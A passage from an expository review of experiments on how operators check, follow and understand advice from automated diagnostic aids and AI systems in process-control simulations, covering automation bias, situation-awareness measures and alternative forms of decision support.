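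The hardest faults were the exception. Participants made 91.1% of the necessary checks for these, compared with 97.6% for the easiest, and most of the shortfall came from the group with the most automated aid. This group usually opened the readings but left out the control actions needed to tell the two possible faults apart. Manzey and colleagues point out that this group, unlike the other two, never had to operate the controls after ordering a repair, and suggest that the habit spread to the checks. The extra effort may also have put them off, since they needed the controls only for checking.

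A higher degree of automation does not always have this effect. In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues ran an earlier version of the task with an aid that acted by itself unless the participant vetoed it. People with that aid spent more time cross-checking than people whose aid only gave advice. Manzey and colleagues note that the aid waited a fixed time for a veto, so participants could not save time by accepting its diagnosis quickly. This may explain why they checked more.

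When the aid was wrong for the first time, 18 of the 42 aided participants ordered the repair it suggested. Only one of the 14 people in the manual group misdiagnosed the same fault, so the advice, rather than the difficulty of the fault, had led people to the wrong answer. Similar numbers followed the wrong diagnosis with each of the three aids (six, seven and five), though with groups of 14 the experiment could reveal only a large difference.

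Even so, the aided participants made fewer wrong diagnoses in total. Over all 19 faults, participants in the manual group ordered a wrong repair at the first attempt about 1.7 times each, compared with about 0.4 times for those with an aid. If people kept following 43% of the aid's wrong diagnoses, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before its users did as badly as the manual group. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, but they are not equally serious in a plant where the aid is most likely to fail on rare and dangerous faults.

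In the final block, participants lost the aid. They diagnosed faults as accurately as in the first block, and faster. Only the group that had used the most automated aid had trouble controlling the cabin. It had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen within range, while the other aided groups had become considerably better. Manzey and colleagues conclude that people could keep up and even develop their knowledge of the system while using a diagnostic aid. But these participants were still making more than nine in ten of the necessary checks, so they were getting practice in reading the symptoms of each fault. The result is therefore weak evidence about operators who have stopped checking.

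### Looking without taking in

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped their checks. The other 11 ordered the wrong repair even though they had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

Because the readings were hidden, these two failures can be told apart. Participants who never opened the contradictory reading could not have known about it. This is check-skipping, and the remedy is to get people to look. Participants who did open it had the evidence on the screen but went wrong afterwards. In terms of Rasmussen's decision ladder, they carried out the observation step but did not identify the system's state. If the readings had been visible all the time, the two groups would have looked the same, and counting checks alone would have put the 11 among the careful operators.

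People who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit, while people who followed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the second group still went through the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to what they saw, an effect they called "looking-but-not-seeing". The timing alone does not prove this, because someone who saw the contradiction and immediately decided to trust the aid would also have been quick.

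The researchers therefore ran another experiment, with 88 engineering students and only the most automated aid. Each student had to pass a 45-minute practical test to take part, according to Reichenbach and colleagues, who first reported the results. This time, the simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis. The student then had to report what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how those readings were related.

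Eleven of the 88 participants accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not made all the necessary checks. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings were related, although the log showed he had opened both. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the aid and still followed it, and he could not give a clear reason. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had needed.

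The only evidence that operators looked at the instruments without taking in the readings is therefore the answers of four people in this experiment and the timing in the previous one. But those four may have inferred what the meter showed from the diagnosis they had just accepted, which implied a normal flow. Still, they did not say that they had seen a low reading and overruled it, so deliberately trusting the aid over the instruments seems to have been rare.

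A plant's record of which screens an operator opened is therefore weak evidence that the operator tested the advice. Requiring operators to open certain readings before accepting a diagnosis would have caught the seven people in the first experiment who skipped something, but not the other 11.

### Meeting a failure beforehand

The second experiment also tested whether people check more carefully once they have seen the aid fail. Half the participants received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The researchers also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the critical wrong one. Each of the resulting groups had 22 people, and the table gives the number who followed the critical diagnosis.

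| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| An earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, of the 44 people who had never seen the aid fail, nine followed it, compared with two of the 44 who had. In the longer sessions, people who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not.

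The results support only part of the theory that trust governs checking through two feedback loops. A failure had a strong and lasting effect. Participants' trust ratings took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and even then participants still checked almost everything. The loop in which success makes people careless was much weaker. Among people who had not seen a failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, but the share of necessary readings they opened did not fall significantly. People who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were also no more likely to follow the wrong one than people who had seen five. Either checking takes longer than two hours to decline, or people decide early on how much to check and change that only after a failure.

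Participants learn different things from different kinds of failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students on AutoCAMS and had to exclude one of them. For half the group, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training. The other half were told that the aid might fail but saw no failures. In the 100-minute test, the aid raised no alarm for two of the 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last fault.

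People who had experienced missed alarms in training checked the system more when nothing seemed wrong, opening 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 among those who had only heard a warning. At the first missed alarm, 18% of the first group failed to notice the fault, compared with 80% of the second. That one experience was enough to bring the second group to a similar level, and only 22% of them failed to notice the fault at the second missed alarm.

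None of this carried over to the diagnoses. Both halves opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking them, and 74% of all participants followed the wrong diagnosis, with hardly any difference between the halves. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues recount, the Berlin group had exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not look around more when no alarm was on. So people seem to trust an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately, which is sensible, since a system can be good at one and poor at the other. Trainers who want operators to guard against both kinds of failure therefore have to stage both.

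In this experiment, unlike the 2012 one, people's earlier checking predicted whether they would follow the wrong diagnosis. Those who followed it had opened 49% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who caught it. About 80% of the commission errors came after an incomplete check, and the rest after a complete one.

Telling people to check is much easier than staging failures, but it works less well. All the Berlin participants had received a warning. Skitka tried stronger measures in a follow-up experiment on the flight task, with 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. Three of them made no significant difference: adding a second crew member, showing the word "Verify" next to every directive, and telling participants that they *must* verify directives rather than that they could. Explaining how aids lead to omission and commission errors, and how to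 avoid them, did help. Participants who received this explanation still followed 2.59 of six wrong directives on average, compared with 3.84 under the ordinary instructions, and they made no fewer omission errors.

### Checking after a night without sleep

The Berlin group tested whether tired people skip more checks, as they should if people skip checks mainly because they have too little energy to spare. Thirty-two engineering students each attended two sessions, a week apart. One ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and the other started at 4 a.m., when the students had been awake for more than 20 hours. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was the daytime session for half the students and the night session for the rest.

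Seven of 16 students followed the wrong diagnosis by day, compared with one of 16 at night. When the aid was right, the students also opened more of the necessary readings at night (97% against 92% by day) and took about three seconds longer over each decision. But they responded more slowly to the icon they had to click and reported that the work took more effort. Those with the more automated aid also had more trouble at night when they had to go back to working by hand.

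The researchers had thought tired people might rely on the aid. They suggest instead that the students knew they were impaired and were careful to compensate, or that checking helped them stay awake. Both explanations fit a single night in a laboratory better than shift work, where an operator may be tired for weeks and no experimenter is watching. But the result suggests that people who skip checks when rested can often make them.

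The daytime errors in this study seem to come mostly from skipped checks. On the critical fault, the seven students who followed the aid had opened 61.5% of the necessary readings on average, while the nine who caught its mistake had opened all of them. Earlier in the session, the seven had checked less and less as the aid kept being right. An average for the whole group can hide this kind of decline.

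### How far the numbers carry

Across these experiments, the proportion of people who followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis ranged from 20% in the larger 2012 experiment to 74% in the one by Bahner and colleagues, although the task hardly changed. A person can meet the first failure only once, so each figure is based on one decision per person, from a few dozen people at most. In the first 2012 experiment, 18 of 42 people followed the wrong diagnosis, and the margin of error runs from about 29% to 58%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 20% and 74%, but nobody has identified which differences in training or procedure do. None of these percentages is a sound estimate for a control room.

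The participants also differ from operators in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They were students with a day or two of training, so they knew less than an operator about what the readings meant. But their training was recent, the researchers had just told them to check, and the sessions lasted only hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that these habits usually develop over months or years, and that they may have underestimated how much people lose when they give up manual work. The aid in their first experiment was wrong once in 19 diagnoses, which gave participants far less time to get used to its being right than an operator has with an aid that is wrong once in 200.

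The aids were not AI systems in today's sense either. The experimenters wrote each diagnosis beforehand and made sure the readings unmistakably contradicted the wrong ones, so a participant who made the complete check and paid attention was bound to find the mistake. A model that calculates its diagnosis from the plant's own sensors is more likely to go wrong when the readings are misleading or ambiguous, and the same readings may then mislead the operator who checks them. Developers may also retrain a learning system, and operators who had learned from experience where it fails would then have to find out again.

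Experiments with newer aids do not always record checks. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), an aid recommended manoeuvring left or right, and on eight trials it recommended the worse option. In one experiment, participants followed it 56.6% of the time on those trials and 75.3% of the time when it was right, so they evidently did not obey it blindly. But they also rejected about a quarter of the good recommendations, so some of those who rejected bad ones may have been going by their first impression without checking anything. Compliance figures also do not distinguish people who accepted bad advice without looking at the evidence from people who looked at it but did not take it in.

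*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) records checks of AI advice on chest X-rays, a task in which the image stays still and nothing gets worse while the reader thinks. For each case, the researchers noted whether the reader took at least one step to inspect the evidence, such as zooming in on the image or, where the system offered one, opening a card with the evidence for its recommendation. This measure is coarser than the Berlin group's, because an AutoCAMS participant who opened only one of four necessary readings would count as having checked.

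## Laboratory experiments that measure what operators understand

Click logs show which readings operators opened. To find out what operators understood from those readings, researchers have to question them, or take the aid away and see how well they perform without it.

### Asking, rating and taking the aid away

Suppose an operator has entered the nitrogen flow that the AI recommended, and the pressure in the methanol tank is recovering. A researcher wants to know whether the operator could explain why.

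Experimenters can measure what operators understand by stopping a simulation and questioning them. Mica Endsley, an engineer who worked on pilots' situation awareness, introduced the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in 1988. The experimenter freezes the simulator at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the screens, and asks, for example, what the nitrogen flow is, why the pressure fell and where it will be in two minutes. The experimenter then marks the answers against the true values stored in the simulator. Because SAGAT relies on memory, an operator who has forgotten the flow but could find it on the screen within a second gets the question wrong. The technique also can't be used in a real plant, because the plant can't be frozen.

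In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers question operators while the screens stay on and the process keeps running. In the original version, operators signal that they are ready for a question, and the researcher times their answer. Operators who are following the process should answer quickly, because they either know the answer or know where to look. However, a question takes up attention when operators may have little to spare. It can also point them to a reading they had overlooked, and the researcher can then no longer measure what they would have understood without that hint.

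The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that participants fill in afterwards. It has ten ratings in three groups: the demands of the situation (such as its complexity), the attention the person could supply, and how well they understood what was going on. The usual score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task, but people cannot rate what they failed to notice. An operator who never saw that the nitrogen had stopped may feel well informed. The formula also mixes understanding with workload. If two operators both rate their understanding at 12 and their supply of attention at 16, but one rates the demands at 15 and the other at 9, their scores are 13 and 19. An aid that made the work easier could therefore raise the score without improving understanding.

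Researchers can also switch the aid off and give the operator a fault to handle alone. This return-to-manual test comes closest to the situation plant managers worry about, but an operator with a weak mental model can still do well by applying a learned rule to a familiar fault. The AutoCAMS participants may have done this when they diagnosed faults as accurately after losing their aid as before. To test reasoning, the experimenter needs a fault that no learned rule fits. A poor result is also hard to interpret, because it may come from a weak mental model or from poor situation awareness.

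### Slower decisions after an expert system failed

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had participants make decisions in a car-navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. In some conditions the system only gave advice, and in the most automated one it decided by itself. The researchers asked participants questions and also took the system away.

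In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people whose expert system decided for them could report the facts of the situation about as well as people who worked alone, but they were worse at explaining what those facts meant. When the system failed, people decided more slowly in the conditions that had lowered their situation awareness. The loss was smaller where people had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. In terms of Rasmussen's decision ladder, these people still observed, but they did less to identify what lay behind their observations.

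This is the classic evidence that advice can reduce people's awareness, and it usefully links the answers to a later difficulty. It is less clear how far the evidence applies to a chemical plant. An operator at a tank sees the effect of each action within minutes, and may learn from it even when a machine chose the action.

### A formaldehyde plant with and without an AI

Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested an AI system with 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, who ran the simulated formaldehyde plant. Twenty-three worked without the AI and 25 with it. The main screen covered six sections of the plant, from the methanol tank to the absorber, and the simulator could raise 80 different alarms, some of them irrelevant. Everyone had the written procedures on a second screen, and the AI group also had the suggestion box.

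Each participant faced three faults. In one, the controller that holds the tank's pressure failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to switch to the slow-starting backup while running the pump at lower power. The hardest began with a failed temperature controller in the heat-recovery section. The participant could not repair it from the control room, so they had to call a supervisor, who sent someone into the field, and then keep the reactor from overheating while more alarms went off.

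Several other papers report on this same experiment, so their agreement is not replication. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the full design, with 92 people in four groups. The first group had paper procedures and unsorted alarms, the second had alarms ranked by priority, the third also had the procedures on screen, and the fourth had the AI as well. Mietkiewicz and colleagues' two groups appear to be the third and fourth. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu and colleagues) covers the same people, as does the published dataset, which is described in *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of their paper on AI support during alarm floods, adds eye tracking for the third and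 fourth groups. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) adds what the observers saw and the questions they asked.

### How the AI arrived at 5.6 cubic metres an hour

When the pressure controller fails, the nitrogen flow falls far below its usual 4 cubic metres an hour or so, although the controller is still in automatic. The influence diagram measures the conflict between readings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ as

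conf = log [ P(*e*₁) × … × P(*e*ₙ) / P(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ) ]

The numerator is the probability of the combination if the readings were independent, and the denominator is its probability under the model. A positive result means that the readings occur together less often than independent readings would.

An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to a diagnosis. Suppose the controller is in automatic 90% of the time, the flow is very low 5% of the time, and the two coincide 0.5% of the time. The fraction is (0.9 × 0.05) / 0.005, or 9, and its natural logarithm is 2.2, so the model flags a conflict. The model then adds a possible fault, a failed controller, to the evidence. If this fault has a prior probability of 1% and occurs together with the automatic setting and the low flow 0.45% of the time, the fraction falls to 0.1 and its logarithm to −2.3. The model no longer finds a conflict,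 and it diagnoses a failed controller.

Next, the model simulates each possible setting in one-minute steps, up to ten minutes ahead, and weighs the outcomes by their cost, such as about a million dollars for an exploding tank. The best option here is to turn automatic control off and set the nitrogen flow to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The second model, trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning), outputs 5.6. Because this is within the range, the box shows the exact figure. The box also names the fault and its possible consequences, so an attentive participant learns part of the reason for the advice.

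The AI's first diagnosis is wrong when the nitrogen supply fails. The symptom, a low flow in automatic mode, is the same as before, so the model again diagnoses a faulty controller. It re-evaluates ten seconds later and, because the flow still does not match the set point, changes its diagnosis to a failed supply. It then recommends switching to the backup, which takes two minutes to come on, and lowering the pump power in the meantime. Its first recommendation for the failed temperature controller does not work either, and it then recommends that the participant call the supervisor.

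### Where the time went

People with the AI acted much sooner when the fault was in the tank. The table gives average times in seconds for 21 people in each group. Reaction time is how long participants took to switch the relevant controller to manual. For the tank faults, response time runs until the last adjustment of the nitrogen flow if the pressure controller failed, or until the switch to the backup if the supply failed.

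| Fault | Reaction, no AI | Reaction, AI | Response, no AI | Response, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature controller | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

Both differences for the failed supply are statistically significant, as is the difference in reaction time for the failed pressure controller. The other three differences could be due to chance. Amazu and colleagues explain in *Managing the unexpected* that the response time for the failed temperature controller is a survival time, measured until the participant lost control of the temperature, so a longer time is better. The AI group's 680 seconds is therefore the worse result, if the difference is real.

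On the tank faults, people with the AI saved most of the time before they touched a control. When the supply failed, people without the AI took about 95 seconds on average from switching the valve to manual to switching to the backup, and people with the AI took about 91. Nearly all of the advantage of more than three minutes came before the switch to manual. Abbas and colleagues mention a likely reason, which is that the box could show the root cause before any alarm went off. The other group had to notice the fault themselves or wait for the alarm. The experiment therefore compared an early warning plus a diagnosis with neither, and an early alarm without any advice might have produced much of the gain in speed.

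Reaction times also varied widely among people with the AI. With the failed pressure controller, the standard deviation of their reaction times was 131 seconds, larger than their mean of 107, compared with 46 seconds for the group without the AI. Some people with the AI must have acted almost at once, and others hardly sooner than people without it. This fits the observers' notes in *Lessons Learnt*. Many participants with the AI preferred the on-screen procedures, some turned to the AI only when they were running out of time, and several did not immediately notice its suggestions. People who tried to follow both the procedures and the AI sometimes thought the two conflicted and gave up on the AI. The experiment therefore measured the effect of having the AI available, which is probably smaller than the effect of using it.

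The AI group's faster responses were not clearly safer. Mietkiewicz and colleagues graded overall performance by how quickly people cleared the low-pressure alarm, so the AI group's better grades on the tank faults mostly reflect its speed. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu and colleagues compared failures directly and found no significant difference between the two groups for any of the three faults, though the consequences were milder with the AI when the nitrogen supply failed. The experiment cannot rank the groups on the alarm flood, because the two statistical models the researchers fitted to the same data gave opposite rankings. One model estimated the chance of success at 31% for the AI group and 36% for the group with only on-screen procedures, and the other estimated 45% and 43%.

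Mietkiewicz and colleagues also write in their abstract that the AI can reduce cognitive workload, but the evidence for this is even weaker. They measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six ratings. The groups did not differ significantly on the overall index or on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort or people's view of their own performance. Only frustration was significantly lower with the AI, which is a benefit but does not show that operators were less overloaded. If the six ratings were independent, there would be about a one in four chance of finding at least one such difference by luck. The AI group's heart rates were also slightly lower, but the difference was borderline on one statistical test and not significant on another, with data from only 14 and 17 people in the two groups.

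### Lower scores on questions during the task

People with the AI scored significantly lower on SPAM for monitoring, for intervention and for the average of its three scores. The third score, planning, was also lower, but not significantly. None of the ten SART ratings differed significantly. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that participants relied too much on the AI, and that people who work through a procedure take longer but come to understand the situation better.

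That may be right, and it agrees with Endsley and Kiris, but the observers did not ask both groups the same questions. They used SPAM as an interview in which participants thought aloud, and Amazu and colleagues list separate wording for participants who had the AI. The questions are paraphrased below.

| Topic | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which alarm should someone verify first, and why? | What is the AI's support about? |
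| Understanding | Why did the low-pressure alarm go off, and what will you do? | What did the AI suggest, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| Projection | What will your action change in the system, and why? | The same question |

A participant who understood the tank but ignored the box could do badly on the AI group's questions about perception and understanding. The timing of the questions also differed. The fault began one minute into the trial, and observers asked many participants the perception question about five minutes later, in about the sixth minute. They asked some in the AI group as early as the second minute, because the AI's suggestions came sooner, so those participants had only about a minute to make sense of the fault before the questions started.

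Different wording cannot explain all the differences in scores, though. Both groups answered the same projection question. The names of the three scores suggest that they follow the order of the questions. If so, the projection question produced the intervention score, which was significantly lower with the AI. That lower score is the best evidence in the experiment that the AI somewhat reduced people's awareness.

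The observers saw that good advice can fail when operators mispredict how the process will respond. Participants were often unsure whether a recommended action was working, and some who thought it had failed switched to another, sometimes wrongly. For example, the backup nitrogen takes two minutes to arrive, so someone who expects the pressure to rise at once may undo the right action after thirty seconds.

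### Did they understand less, or need to know less?

A low score during the task may also mean that there was less to keep track of. On both tank faults, people with the AI had significantly fewer alarms. If the pressure is recovering and the box shows no new problem, an operator can reasonably turn to other things, and may be dividing their attention well by the standard of Moray and Inagaki's optimal observer. The lower score would matter only if something else went wrong.

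The experiment did not test that. No trial left the AI giving wrong advice or took the AI away. The closest case was the failed nitrogen supply, where the AI's first diagnosis was wrong, but it corrected itself within seconds, before an inattentive participant had much to lose. The reaction time measure stopped when participants switched the valve to manual, which could not bring the nitrogen back, so it rewarded them for following the wrong diagnosis quickly. Switching to manual is a sensible troubleshooting step, and the procedure also starts with it, but someone who did it without thinking got the same credit as someone who was testing the valve.

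A further trial could have separated the explanations by giving both groups a new fault, such as methanol leaking from the bottom of the tank, with the AI switched off. If the people who had used the AI had done as well as the others, their low SPAM scores would have reflected what they needed to know at the time. If they had done worse, it would have meant that the AI had kept them from learning about the tank. Because the trials took only about an hour in all, this test would have shown only whether beginners failed to gain knowledge. Studies would need to run for months to show whether experienced operators lose knowledge they already have.

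Some other measurements do not fit the explanation that people with the AI simply stopped keeping track of the plant. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu and colleagues counted how many process displays each participant opened, and the groups did not differ significantly for any fault. People with the AI did open fewer procedures when the pressure controller failed. The display count is much coarser than the record of necessary readings in AutoCAMS, because a participant could open the tank display and look only at the slider. But a large fall in checking would probably have shown up in it.

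Abbas and colleagues found that, during critical alarms, people with the AI looked more at the suggestion box and the controls and less at the procedures. They also fixed their gaze for longer, moved their eyes less, and had smaller pupils. Abbas and colleagues think the people with the AI were processing information in a more focused way, or perhaps found the task less demanding or less engaging. Eye movements alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

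Within the AI group, however, people who set the controls closer to the AI's figures tended to have higher SPAM scores, as did people who acknowledged its suggestions more often. These correlations may not mean that following the AI improves awareness, because two of the AI group's three questions were about the AI, which gave an advantage to people who had paid attention to the box. Abbas and colleagues do not include them among the correlations they discuss as significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. They report in their abstract that the AI increased situation awareness, although their own comparison of the two groups found lower awareness in the AI group.

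### Why the two scores disagreed

SPAM detected a difference between people with and without the AI, but SART did not. The two measures also differed in how well they predicted failure. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu and colleagues pooled all four groups and ran a stepwise regression on the measures, a method that keeps only the predictors that improve the fit. The SART score remained as a strong predictor of failure, while SPAM was dropped.

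Participants filled in SART after each trial, when many must have known how it had gone. Someone whose reactor has just overheated will probably rate the situation as complex and their own understanding as poor, so their score reflects the failure rather than predicting it. The link between SART and failure is therefore weak evidence that the AI left the important kind of awareness intact. The SPAM answers came before the outcome, which makes them the fairer test of prediction, and the regression gives little reason to think that they predicted much. However, stepwise methods can drop a useful measure when others carry the same information, so SPAM may have had some relation to failure that this analysis did not detect.

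Self-ratings were unreliable in another way. Abbas and colleagues compared a few participants in pairs. In one pair, a participant who worked from the on-screen procedures, ignored the AI and failed rated their trust in the AI higher than a participant who used it and recovered quickly. Abbas and colleagues suppose that the first participant believed, in hindsight, that following the AI would have gone better. Trust ratings collected at the end of a session can reflect this kind of regret.

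Some participants found SPAM's questions intrusive, particularly when they were short of time or facing many alarms, though the observers tried to ask at suitable times. Amazu and colleagues still preferred SPAM to SART and SAGAT because it let them see what people were thinking at critical points. They concluded that plants could use such questions only in drills and training.

The difference in projection is therefore worth taking seriously, but it comes from one experiment with students, and the observers' questions and timing favoured the group without the AI. The experiment shows that people can follow sound advice without being able to explain well what that advice will do. It is still unclear whether they would have coped worse on their own.

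### When the operator and the AI see different plants

SPAM and SAGAT compare the operator's picture of the process with the process itself. When a machine also diagnoses faults, the operator's picture may differ from the machine's diagnosis, and someone has to notice the difference. *Assessment of Situation Awareness Conflict Risk between Human and AI* (Wen, Amin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to quantify it.

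Wen and colleagues use the example of a tank that separates oil from gas. The operator reads the oil level from a glass tube, while the automatic controller gets it from a pressure sensor. The two can disagree because one has a wrong reading, because they draw different conclusions from the same reading, or both. Wen and colleagues give each side a set of probabilities over the possible interpretations and calculate the distance between the two sets. They use that distance to derive how likely a conflict is and how severe it would be, then combine these into a risk. They say someone should act when the risk is above 0.5.

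They tested the method in a 3,000-second simulation, adding errors one after another. With small measurement errors on either side, the risk stayed below 0.5. A faulty sensor raised it sharply, and adding a logic error to the controller raised it further. When they repaired the sensor but made the simulated operator misunderstand the situation, the risk fluctuated even more.

No people took part. A standard industrial controller stood in for the AI and a simpler one for the operator, so the researchers knew both interpretations exactly. They also chose the parameters that convert distance into risk, and the limit of 0.5 depends on those choices. In a control room, the AI's probabilities might be available from its software, but measuring the operator's would take something like SPAM questions every minute or so, which no operator could put up with during a disturbance.

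Wen and colleagues assess conflict from the human's side because they assume people are better at recognising new situations, which is doubtful for a student with an hour's training. A small distance would not prove that all was well either. In their separator, the operator can see the level through a glass tube, independently of the controller's sensor, and so can notice when the sensor is faulty. At the methanol tank, the AI and the operator rely on the same flowmeter. If it sticks at a normal reading while the nitrogen fails, they can agree completely and both be wrong.

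## Experiments that change the form of the advice

If the methanol tank's flowmeter sticks at a normal reading while the nitrogen supply fails, an operator who gets only a recommended flow has little reason to suspect the meter. A display that compares the gas going in with the liquid going out might reveal the fault, but the operator would have to do more of the thinking. Designers can often choose between these two forms of support without changing the underlying model.

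The forms differ in how much of the decision ladder they leave to the operator. This table begins with those that leave the most.

| Form of support | What the operator still has to do | Tasks in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that something needs attention | Everything after the alert | Chess |
| A display of the physical constraints | Identify the fault, weigh the goals, plan and act | Control task |
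| Evidence for and against several diagnoses | Settle on a diagnosis, then plan and act | One-off judgements |
| Hints about the available options | Compare the options and choose | Flight simulator |
| A recommended action | Accept or reject it | Mostly one-off judgements |
| Automatic action | Watch, and take over if necessary | Plant simulator |

Some experiments use one-off judgements, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same face. Each case is independent and nothing gets worse while the person thinks, so these experiments understate the harm delay can do. They also leave out the feedback an operator gets from the plant, such as a pressure that fails to recover. They are more informative about how people weigh advice against their own knowledge, which operators also have to do, but the percentages they report do not apply to a plant.

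### A warning without an answer

INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, they received *action signals*, which showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, they received *attention signals*, which marked the same kind of moment as critical but suggested no move. They also played games without help.

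Players made better moves at the critical moments with action signals, but they made more mistakes and took longer over their moves once the help stopped. Attention signals improved the critical moves less, but they also improved the moves that followed. Both kinds of signal were better than no help. INSEAD Knowledge gives the direction of these after-effects but not their size.

The researchers think players who were given a move put in less effort and were unprepared for the position it led to. One participant admitted to getting lazy and no longer calculating. Another reason may be that an optimal recommendation assumes optimal follow-up moves, which a person may fail to find, as Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after move A a chess engine would win 90% of games and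 a club player 50%, while after move B they would win 80% and 65%. The engine recommends A, but the club player does worse with A than with B, even when concentrating fully.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by having fresh players take over the same positions. If they struggled just as much, the cause would be the positions rather than a loss of concentration.

Both problems could arise at the tank, where an operator may undo the switch to the backup nitrogen before the gas arrives. The suggestion box could reduce this risk by showing when the pressure should start to recover.

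People have to work out more for themselves with attention signals than with action signals. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone, while weaker players got less. The researchers favour action signals when there is no time to think, such as when an aircraft's warning system tells the pilots how to avoid a collision.

Control rooms also already have many alarms to draw operators' attention, and some of them are irrelevant. The chess players got a signal only when a move was critical, so replacing a plant's recommendations with more alarms would not repeat the chess experiment.

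### A display of the physical constraints

*Ecological interface design*, which Vicente and Rasmussen set out in 1992, aims to make the physical constraints of a process visible. These are the relations that must hold among its variables, such as the balance between what enters and leaves a vessel. To support all three of Rasmussen's levels of control, the display should let operators act directly on the objects they see, match each pattern on the screen to one condition of the process, and show how the equipment serves the plant's goals so that operators can reason about unforeseen faults.

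For the gas above the methanol, one such constraint is

rate of pressure change = (*p* / *V*) × (*q*gas − *q*liquid)

where *p* is the pressure, *V* is the volume of the gas space, *q*gas is the nitrogen flowing in (measured at the tank's pressure) and *q*liquid is the methanol flowing out. This assumes a steady temperature and ignores the methanol vapour. Suppose the gas space is 40 cubic metres, the pressure is 1,000 millibars, the pump draws 4 cubic metres an hour and no nitrogen arrives. The pressure then falls by 100 millibars an hour, or about 1.7 a minute. Halving the pump's flow halves the rate.

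A display could draw the two flows as bars side by side, next to the pressure trend. When the nitrogen fails, the gas bar shrinks, and the operator can see that reducing the liquid flow would help. If the flowmeter sticks, the bars stay equal while the pressure falls. That combination breaks the constraint, so either a meter is wrong or something is leaving by another route, such as a broken nozzle. The display makes this contradiction hard to miss but doesn't diagnose it. The liquid level would help the operator tell which explanation is right.

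In the 1990s, Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Kim Vicente tested this approach in a six-month experiment. A handful of people repeatedly ran a simulated process that heated water in two reservoirs, using either an ecological display or a conventional diagram of the equipment. Average performance was similar, but people with the conventional diagram occasionally took much longer than usual. The researchers also found that the ecological display could improve people's understanding of the process, but only if they reflected on what it showed. With so few participants, individual differences could account for much of this.

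This approach requires designers to analyse the process and provide a sensor for each term in the balance. The operator then has to do the diagnosis, which may be too much when several parts of the plant fail together.

### Evidence for and against several diagnoses

Most AI advisers give an answer and then reasons for it, an approach that the computer scientist Tim Miller calls "recommend and defend". He proposed an alternative, *evaluative AI*, which gives evidence for and against each of several hypotheses and leaves the user to decide between them.

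One way to measure the evidence is by how much more likely it is under one hypothesis than under another. For the two faults at the tank,

weight of evidence = ln [ P(*e* | failed supply) / P(*e* | failed controller) ]

where *e* is a reading. A low nitrogen flow in automatic mode is about equally likely under both faults, so its weight is close to zero. Now suppose the operator opens the valve by hand and the flow stays near zero. If the probability of that reading is 95% with a failed supply and 2% with a failed controller, its weight is 3.9, which strongly favours the failed supply. An operator who saw these weights would know that the first reading settles nothing and that opening the valve would be a useful test. The suggestion box tells the operator to switch to manual without explaining that the result will distinguish the two faults.

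In 2024, Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of evaluative AI on one-off judgements. People who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis decided more accurately than people who received a recommendation. They relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also rejected its help slightly more often when it was right. Engineers have since built a tool for power grids on the same idea, but on a grid the evidence may change while the operator is reading it.

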